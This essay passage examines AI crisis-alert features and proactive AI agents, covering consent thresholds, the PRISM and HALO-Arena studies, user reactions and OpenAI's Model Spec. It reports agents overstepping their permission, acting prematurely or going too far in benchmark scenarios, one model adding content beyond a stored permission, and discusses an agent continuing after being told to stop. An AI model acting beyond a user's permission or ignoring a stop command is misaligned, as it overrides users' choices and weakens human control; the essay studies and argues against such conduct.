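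Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described a more limited system in December 2025. When its software detects that a user may be at risk of suicide or self-harm, it shows a banner with helplines and other sources of support. The company did not describe alerting anyone else.

### What the law requires

Two American state laws now require operators of companion chatbots to have a crisis protocol, according to *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a review published by an app company. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, forbids operators to offer a companion chatbot without a protocol that includes such a referral, and requires them to publish the protocol. From July 2027, the California law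 will also require them to report each year how many referrals they made.

Both laws are about what the chatbot shows the user. The enacted text of the Californian law requires only the referral to the user, although ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* describes it as also requiring notice to parents or authorities in some cases. It is debatable whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT is a "companion" under either law.

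In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules much closer to a compulsory Trusted Contact. The draft covered AI services that imitate human personality and form emotional relationships with users. If a user explicitly spoke of carrying out suicide or self-harm, a human would have to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Adults could not avoid this by declining to enrol, whereas under the American laws they can ignore the crisis line number they are shown.

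### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to think and behave. When a user wants help with a legal activity that would be dangerous only to that user, Claude has to weigh the user's welfare against their autonomy, and Anthropic thinks it should generally err on the side of autonomy. So if a man plans to climb a dangerous mountain alone, Claude should give him useful advice about the route, perhaps with a warning.

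Under the constitution, Claude should also point users to emergency services or give basic safety information when life is at risk, whatever instructions it has from operators, the businesses that build products on Claude. For example, if a shop has told Claude to discuss only deliveries and a customer writes that he has taken an overdose, Claude should still tell him to call an ambulance.

These two principles are compatible because giving someone a phone number leaves the decision with them. The first is harder to apply to suicide. The document as a whole suggests that Claude should not simply defer to a suicidal user, although the first principle, read literally, could imply that it should, since suicide is legal in many countries and may endanger nobody else. The document asks Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing, and it lets them tell Claude to stop suggesting professional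 help with personal struggles only if there are no signs of risk. Anthropic thus treats a request to drop the subject as something to respect in ordinary circumstances but question when there is reason to fear for the user's life, much as a doctor would question a refusal of treatment after a suicide attempt.

### Reasons to do more

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents knew she was anxious and later depressed, but they did not know she was suicidal, and neither did her best friend or her therapist. Months later, the friend looked through Sophie's laptop and found a nearly 1,800-page conversation with ChatGPT, which Sophie had been using as a therapist called Harry. Her mother gave the log to NPR, which reports that the chatbot had recommended the 988 Lifeline, though nobody knows whether Sophie called. Her mother believes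 that confiding in ChatGPT kept Sophie from opening up to other people.

Rottenberg's case is the best argument for alerts, because ChatGPT had information that several people who loved her would have acted on. It also shows the weakness of an opt-in system. She hid her state from everyone who might have served as her contact, so she might never have named one. But she might have named one a year earlier if ChatGPT had asked her when she signed up.

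Repeating a referral may not be enough either. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, are suing OpenAI, and their lawyer says that ChatGPT "relentlessly validated" what he told it. OpenAI responded, according to PolitiFact, that the chatbot had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. If that number is right, there is reason to doubt that another referral would have helped. Neither the number nor Rottenberg's death shows that an alert would have helped. Families and journalists learn about conversations that ended in a death, but seldom about those that helped someone through a crisis.

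### Reasons to do less

False alarms are one reason for caution. If all of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users had enrolled and the automated systems wrongly flagged one in a thousand, there would be about 900,000 mistaken flags a week, compared with at most 1.35 million correct ones. Human reviewers would catch many of the mistakes, but only by reading the private conversations of people who were never in danger. A novelist flagged for writing a suicide scene might just be annoyed, but a man whose wife receives an alert about him during a custody dispute could suffer real harm, and OpenAI cannot take the message back.

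People may also stop confiding. Trans Lifeline makes this argument about crisis lines that send the police, and it may apply even more strongly to chatbots, which many people talk to because a chatbot isn't a person and won't tell anyone. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues that users who cannot have emotional conversations on regulated services move to role-play communities or downloadable models, where nobody is watching for signs of danger, instead of finding human support. The paper also cites research in which companion chatbots reduced suicidal thoughts among some students who had no one else to talk to.

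Xu and colleagues discuss services that refuse such conversations or remove the warmth from them, not alerts. But their reasoning also applies to alerts, because a user who fears one has the same reason to go elsewhere as a user the chatbot turns away. They give no figure for how many people leave. They also count a system's failure to interrupt self-harm as a safety failure.

This objection is much stronger against mandatory alerts than against Trusted Contact, because people who have not enrolled have no alert to fear and those who have can remove their contact. The best way to help more people without driving others away is therefore probably to offer the feature to everyone at sign-up and keep it optional. OpenAI could also publish how many people have enrolled, how many alerts it has sent, and how often the user turned out to be in danger. The Community Safety Report it has promised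 for early 2027 is about preventing violence, according to Constantin, so it may not include any of these figures.

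## AI agents that act without being asked

OpenAI sends a Trusted Contact alert only in a suspected crisis, but its Dots act in everyday situations. Dots are proactive agents, AI systems that offer help or act without waiting for an instruction. OpenAI launched them for Pro subscribers in September 2026 and opened them to people who pay $20 a month on 2 December. They can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026).

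OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that Dots will "find ways to help before you ask". In one example, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy without being told to, but starts a refund request only when the user approves. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that purchases through Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature, also need the user's approval. In 2025, OpenAI similarly told Sherwood News that it had trained its earlier ChatGPT agent to ask permission before tasks with real-world consequences, such as online purchases.

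The user of an AI agent that acts without being asked has usually agreed to something, if only by connecting her email account, and can usually answer a question within minutes. The agent's maker therefore has much less reason to rely on presumed consent than a doctor treating an unconscious patient.

### From silence to an irreversible act

Suppose Nadia's agent can read her email and calendar. It finds that she is flying to Chicago on Friday and has not booked a hotel. It could take any of six steps, and each needs a different permission:

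1. **Silence.** Nadia sees nothing, but the agent has already read her messages, so it needed her permission to look.
2. **A reminder.** It tells her that she has no hotel for Friday. She only has to have agreed to receive such messages.
3. **A suggestion.** It names a hotel and asks whether to book it. This needs no further permission, though it may steer her choice.
4. **A draft.** It fills in the booking form and leaves it unsent. Nadia must have agreed to its using her personal details in this way, but nobody else is relying on the result yet.
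5. **A reversible act.** It books a room that she can cancel free of charge. Now it has committed her to something, so it needs authority to make bookings, either for this one or for bookings of this kind up to a certain price.
6. **An irreversible act.** It pays for a room with no refunds. It needs her approval of this purchase, or an earlier permission that plainly covers it.

The fifth step can turn into the sixth if Nadia does not notice the booking before the cancellation deadline. A reversible act therefore has to come with a message telling her about it.

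### When to step in

An agent must still choose among the steps it is permitted to take. The usual rule is to compare two mistakes. Let *F* be the loss from stepping in when the user does not want help, *M* the loss from staying silent when she does, and *p* the probability that she wants it. A correct choice has zero loss.

Stepping in is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. The expected cost of silence is *p* × *M*. Stepping in is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *F* is less than *p* × *M*, which rearranges to

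*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The doctor deciding whether to act on a 70% forecast weighed her two possible errors in the same way.

Suppose Nadia has a dentist's appointment this afternoon, and the dentist charges $49 if she misses it. If a needless reminder bothers her about as much as losing $1, the agent should send a calendar reminder whenever the chance that she needs it exceeds 1/(1 + 49), or 2%. But *F* rises with the number of reminders the agent sends, because forty a day make each one more annoying and she may stop reading them. The low threshold for this reminder therefore doesn't justify reminding her about nearly everything.

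The hotel room costs $120 with no refund, and tomorrow the price will rise by $30. If Nadia is staying with a friend, buying it wastes $120, and if she needs it, waiting costs her $30. Booking it now is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that she needs it is above 120/(120 + 30), or 80%. If cancelling cost her $10 in fees and trouble, that threshold would fall to 10/(10 + 30), or 25%.

These figures cover only buying and staying silent, but the agent could also ask. If a question costs Nadia $1 whatever she answers, buying the non-refundable room without asking is better only if (1 − *p*) × 120 is less than 1, so the agent would have to be more than 99% sure. For the cancellable room, it would have to be more than 90% sure. When the user can answer, asking is therefore better for most purchases. German law similarly requires an uninvited helper to wait for the owner's decision unless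 delay is dangerous.

### PRISM's threshold

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, build a threshold of this kind into an agent that follows what people do on a computer and decides whether to offer help. They estimate two probabilities: *n*, that the user needs help, and *a*, that she would accept it if the agent offered. An offer costs *F* if she turns it down. Silence costs *M* only if she needed help and would have accepted it, so its expected cost is *a* × *n* × *M*. The agent should speak when

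*a* ≥ *F* / (*F* + *n* × *M*).

If she certainly needs help, *n* is 1 and this becomes the simpler rule. Suppose a missed chance to help is twice as bad as a needless offer. The chance that she would accept must then be at least 33% if she certainly needs help, 50% if she is as likely as not to need it, and 83% if there is a one in ten chance that she needs it.

PRISM first makes a quick estimate of the chance that the user will accept an offer of help. If the estimate falls within 0.1 of the threshold, the model reasons at greater length before deciding whether to make the offer. In one comparison, it did this in about 11% of cases, which cut the share of unwanted offers from 28.9% to 21.2%. Reasoning at length about every case was slower and cut the share only to 24.8%.

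Fu and colleagues tested the system on 233 recorded sequences of coding, writing and everyday activity. About 23% of its offers were unwanted, compared with 50% for an earlier agent trained for the same kind of task. It still detected nearly 99% of the occasions for help. Three language models judged by majority vote whether help was wanted, and their judgments matched those of human volunteers on 89% of the events that both assessed.

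It is less clear how much of this success the formula explains. According to an appendix to the paper, the reported results use a different threshold, *n* × *M* / (*F* + *n* × *M*), which requires more confidence as the need grows, the opposite of what the derivation supports. Yet when Fu and colleagues raised the penalty for false alarms, the agent made fewer unwanted offers and missed more chances to help, as the derived formula predicts and the one in the appendix does not. The results are good evidence that an agent can learn to interrupt less, but weaker evidence for this formula.

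The penalties for missing a chance to help and for interrupting are also fixed in advance. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that missing a chance to help becomes worse as a deadline approaches, and that an interruption is less annoying when the user is visibly stuck.

### Why a cost rule cannot represent a refusal

Suppose Nadia has told her agent never to book a hotel without asking her. An engineer using only the cost rule might treat this as evidence that she doesn't want the room, and lower *p* to 5%. On most days that would stop the purchase. But suppose a conference fills the city while Nadia is on a plane and can't be reached, and she may lose a $3,000 contract without a room. The threshold for the $120 room falls to 120/3,120, or about 4%, so the agent buys it. Under this rule, high enough stakes can override her instruction.

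The engineer could instead make *F* enormous, on the ground that ignoring an instruction damages her trust as well as her bank balance. This accurately describes part of the harm and would prevent many bad purchases, but a large enough loss could still outweigh her instruction. Making *F* infinite would rule this out, but *F* would then be a prohibition written as a number rather than a measure of harm.

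Doctors do not weigh a competent refusal against the patient's chance of survival. An agent can respect a refusal in the same way by ruling out the forbidden act before it compares the consequences of its options, then using the threshold to choose among the remaining steps. Nadia's instruction forbids a booking but not a reminder, so the agent could send her an urgent message to read when she lands, with a booking form ready for her approval.

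She may lose the contract because of the ban. If she doesn't want that risk, she can change the instruction, for example by allowing cancellable bookings whenever she is travelling. Many users will want exceptions like this. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* that people differ in how much initiative they want an assistant to take, and give "Always ask before purchases over $50" as an example of a standing preference. An agent can apply a limit like that directly, without estimating anything.

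### How current models do on HALO-Arena

*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models choose the right step. Its test, HALO-Arena, simulates the digital lives of 50 people in ten areas, including family, health, travel and personal finance. Each person has email, a calendar, chats, contacts and a wallet, as well as a database and text files that the agent can search.

There are 400 scenarios, eight for each person. A quarter involve something missing that a future activity depends on, a quarter an activity that has got stuck, a quarter a harm that has not happened yet, and a quarter only a benefit the person could miss without losing anything. A language model wrote the scenarios, and human reviewers checked each one. Events arrive one by one, and nobody asks the agent for help. At a given point, the agent may search the records without limit before taking one action or none.

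Pei and colleagues collected 8,000 responses, 800 from each of ten models. One of twenty trained annotators judged each response. Annotators accepted a response if it gave well-founded, useful help at the right time and within the user's permission, or if the agent had rightly done nothing. The table gives percentages of each model's responses. "Acted" means the agent changed the user's commitments or did something that affected others, such as paying or sending a message.

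| Model | Acceptable | Did nothing | Acted | Too early | Went too far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.9 | 30.1 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 31.8 | 15.1 | 10.9 | 8.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 65.3 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 21.4 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 56.6 | 2.6 | 15.6 | 24.3 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.8 | 3.9 | 29.9 | 27.6 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55.1 | 0.4 | 27.4 | 25.4 | 19.8 |
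| GLM-5.3-Flash | 54.1 | 4.9 | 18.6 | 23.9 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.8 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 26.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.5 | 20.6 | 6.0 | 22.5 | 11.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.4 | 5.0 | 12.9 | 27.8 | 17.3 |

Annotators rejected 3,575 responses, and 61.2% of those were premature, excessive or both. Premature responses were almost three times as common as late ones. The pattern held in all ten areas of life and for every kind of need.

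The two best models did nothing about 30% of the time, far more often than most of the others. They wrongly held back in about 7% of all their responses, but they lost less from this than other models lost from constantly interrupting. At 623 points where annotators had judged both Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened much more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. It gained 6 percentage points from extra interventions that annotators accepted and lost 21 from speaking or acting when it should have stayed silent.

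However, silence alone does not make an agent good, since Qwen3.5-9B also did nothing in a fifth of its responses and came second from last. Annotators accepted 59% of reminders when the agent had first read something relevant in the files or database, compared with 41% when it had not. The difference shrank to about 9 percentage points when Pei and colleagues compared responses at the same point in a scenario and allowed for differences between models. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched slightly more before its justified silences than before its accepted interventions, so an agent may have read files or data even when it says nothing to the user.

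Well-timed responses could still be poor. Among those that were rejected, about half the reminders gave too little help, and about three-quarters of the completed acts went too far. In a household scenario, one model passed on a warning not to prise open a stuck panel and explained how to get it repaired. Another suggested freeing the panel and gave no usable contact.

In a family scenario, the stored permission allowed the agent to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent only those words, and the annotator accepted the message. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the restriction but added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, which the annotator judged excessive. The longer message may well have been more useful to the recipient, but the user had not agreed to it, just as Mrs Schloendorff had agreed to an examination but not to an operation.

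These percentages do not measure how often agents overstep in daily life. Pei and colleagues chose the mix of scenarios, and the simulated users never reacted to interruptions or grew tired of repeated ones. The annotators also had broadly similar backgrounds, and other people might welcome help that the annotators found intrusive.

Models show a similar weakness when their timing is compared with the judgment of the people in the conversation. In *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 89 participants held 35 group chats, wrote 384 messages that could have helped the discussion, and marked when they would have welcomed each one. Fifteen models then followed the chats turn by turn and had to decide when to send each message. They placed 46.4% of the messages before any participant would have wanted them. People who had not been in the chats were too early in 39.7% of cases,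 so the task is hard for humans too. Of the models' explanations for speaking, 93% gave only the message's relevance as a reason, and almost none discussed waiting.

### How people react to unrequested help

Help can be unwelcome even when it is accurate and well timed. Harari and Amir's *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) reports two experiments on what they call self-threat, the feeling that an event casts doubt on one's competence or independence.

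In the first, 761 full-time workers in the United States imagined preparing a presentation for a client. In the scenario, they received help from either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor, with or without asking for it. They rated unrequested help as more threatening, with an average of 2.76 against 2.10 for requested help. Whether people had asked accounted for about 6% of the variation in ratings after setting aside the study's other factors (partial eta squared = 0.061).

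Most of that effect came from the human helper, Taylor, whose threat rating rose from 1.83 to 2.83 when the help was unrequested (0.069). ChatGPT's rose only from 2.37 to 2.70 (0.008). People found ChatGPT more threatening than Taylor when they had asked for help, perhaps because returning a favour makes help from a colleague easier to accept.

The second experiment, with 571 workers, compared three versions of an AI assistant in PowerPoint. One waited for a request, one offered help and asked whether to proceed, and one produced a draft unasked. Threat ratings for the three versions were 2.47, 2.93 and 2.84 respectively, with an effect size of 0.022. The difference between offering help and producing a draft unasked was not statistically significant. In both experiments, people who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help or use the assistant again.

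These effects are modest, and people were reacting to a few sentences about an imaginary task. That task was a client presentation, which puts someone's professional skill on display, so an unrequested reminder about a dentist appointment might not feel threatening. The second experiment suggests that asking "Would you like me to proceed?" may not stop unrequested help from feeling threatening. The unrequested draft committed nobody to anything, and the worker could delete it. Before a purchase, asking still matters because it leaves the decision with the user, however she feels about being asked.

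A small study of real use found more open resistance. Li, Maram and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Not Now*, gave ten computer science graduates an AI helper in a puzzle game about parallel programming. It offered advice every time a player made a new link on the board, unless the player had switched this feature off. At least five of the ten minimised or abandoned the helper. Four found its explanations useful when they had started the exchange themselves. Players also complained of generic answers, so interruptions were not the only problem.

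### What OpenAI tells its models about intent

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions do not cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

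OpenAI's updated Model Spec still ranks instructions by authority, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A new section explains how a model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what a user wants.

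*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version of the spec with the old one. Under the spec, models should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. If the user might not endorse a request on reflection, or a new opportunity has come up that she might want, the model should check with her. It should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden task or doing it indirectly.

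According to the passage he quotes on acting beyond a request, a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful when something unexpected happens, but one that privately decides what a person "really" wants risks paternalism. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that she could regret it, but it must not treat its prediction that she will have second thoughts as "a decision the user has already made". DeGrazia and Millum make the same point about predicting a patient's choice.

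A user could authorise an agent to wait until morning before sending any email she writes after midnight. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of guidance, which people have consented to because it serves their own longer-term goals, from goals that someone else defines or enforces for them. The same delay would be paternalistic if OpenAI imposed it on everyone without asking.

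The Model Spec is more helpful on general principles than on difficult cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when considerations conflict. He also regrets that users can now override the rule about controlling and communicating side effects. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, says OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully meet the new version. Tests such as HALO-Arena are therefore better evidence of how agents behave than the Model Spec is, since it describes what OpenAI is aiming for.

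### Told to stop while preventing a loss

Tom's agent detects that his hard disk is failing and starts copying his photographs to another disk. Halfway through, Tom types "Stop". The agent calculates that he will probably lose the remaining photographs.

The agent should stop and immediately tell the user that it has stopped. In most cases the pause takes a few seconds, and he can tell it to continue. He may also know something the agent doesn't, perhaps that he already has a copy or that the agent is putting private pictures in a folder his colleagues can open.

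The case for carrying on is strongest if the disk may fail within those few seconds. A soft paternalist could compare Tom to the man on Mill's bridge, but Tom has told the agent to stop, whereas that man had not told the stranger to let go. The agent may also be wrong to believe that Tom misunderstands the situation. People most need a stop command when an agent is confidently wrong, and a command that worked only when the agent agreed would fail in those cases. The Model Spec also requires models to support attempts to correct them or shut them down.

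Stopping immediately can also cause harm. Suppose Tom tells the agent to stop changing his flight when it has cancelled the old ticket but not yet bought the new one. A surgeon whose patient withdraws consent during an operation under local anaesthetic still has to close the wound, but that does not mean the agent may buy the ticket anyway. It should stop, tell Tom that he now has no flight, and ask what he wants. Better still, its designers could make it book the new flight before cancelling the old one, so that he has a flight whenever it stops. Tom could also decide beforehand that "stop" means "finish the current step safely".

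### An instruction that no longer fits

In January, Priya tells her agent never to email her landlord because her lawyer is handling a dispute. The dispute ends in April. In June the landlord writes to offer her a new lease and wants an answer by Friday.

The ban probably no longer serves its purpose, and an agent that considered only that purpose would accept the lease. But Priya may now have other reasons to keep the ban, such as plans to move. The agent can draft a reply, remind her of the deadline, and ask whether the January instruction still applies, all without breaking the ban.

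If Priya cannot answer before Friday, the agent should leave the email unsent. Its position is something like that of a doctor holding an old refusal card. The dispute has ended, so her original reason has gone, but that does not show that she wants to renew the lease. Losing a flat is serious, but it is not like a patient's imminent death, and it does not justify going against what she said when her current wishes are in doubt.

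The agent should treat an outdated permission in the opposite way. If Priya had told it in January to accept any lease below a certain rent, and in May it had booked her a removal van to another city, it should ask her before accepting the lease in June. In both cases the agent avoids committing her to something she may no longer want.

### A permission the user has forgotten

ChatGPT can also act on permissions that people give once and then stop thinking about. Its Scheduled Tasks can repeat at set times or run whenever a certain event occurs, for example updating a presentation each time new feedback arrives by email, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*.

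Suppose that two years ago Daniel told an agent to forward every message from his accountant to his wife. They have since separated, and he has forgotten the arrangement. The agent has Daniel's actual consent, so it doesn't need to presume it. But he can't withdraw that consent unless he remembers giving it. Mrs Malette carried her card with her, which was some evidence that she still meant what it said, but Daniel's silence is no sign that he still wants the messages forwarded.

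The agent could remind Daniel, but reminders are also interruptions. If an agent asked every month whether to keep buying the same $15 bag of coffee, most people would turn off the reminders or stop using the agent. The threshold can determine how often to ask. A forgotten coffee order wastes $15 at a time and Daniel will notice the bags, so a line in a yearly summary may be enough. Forwarding financial messages can do harm that he never sees and cannot undo, so that permission should expire after a few months unless he renews it.

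The agent should also ask sooner if it learns circumstances have changed. In Daniel's case, a message from a divorce lawyer would be reason enough to hold the next email and check with him.
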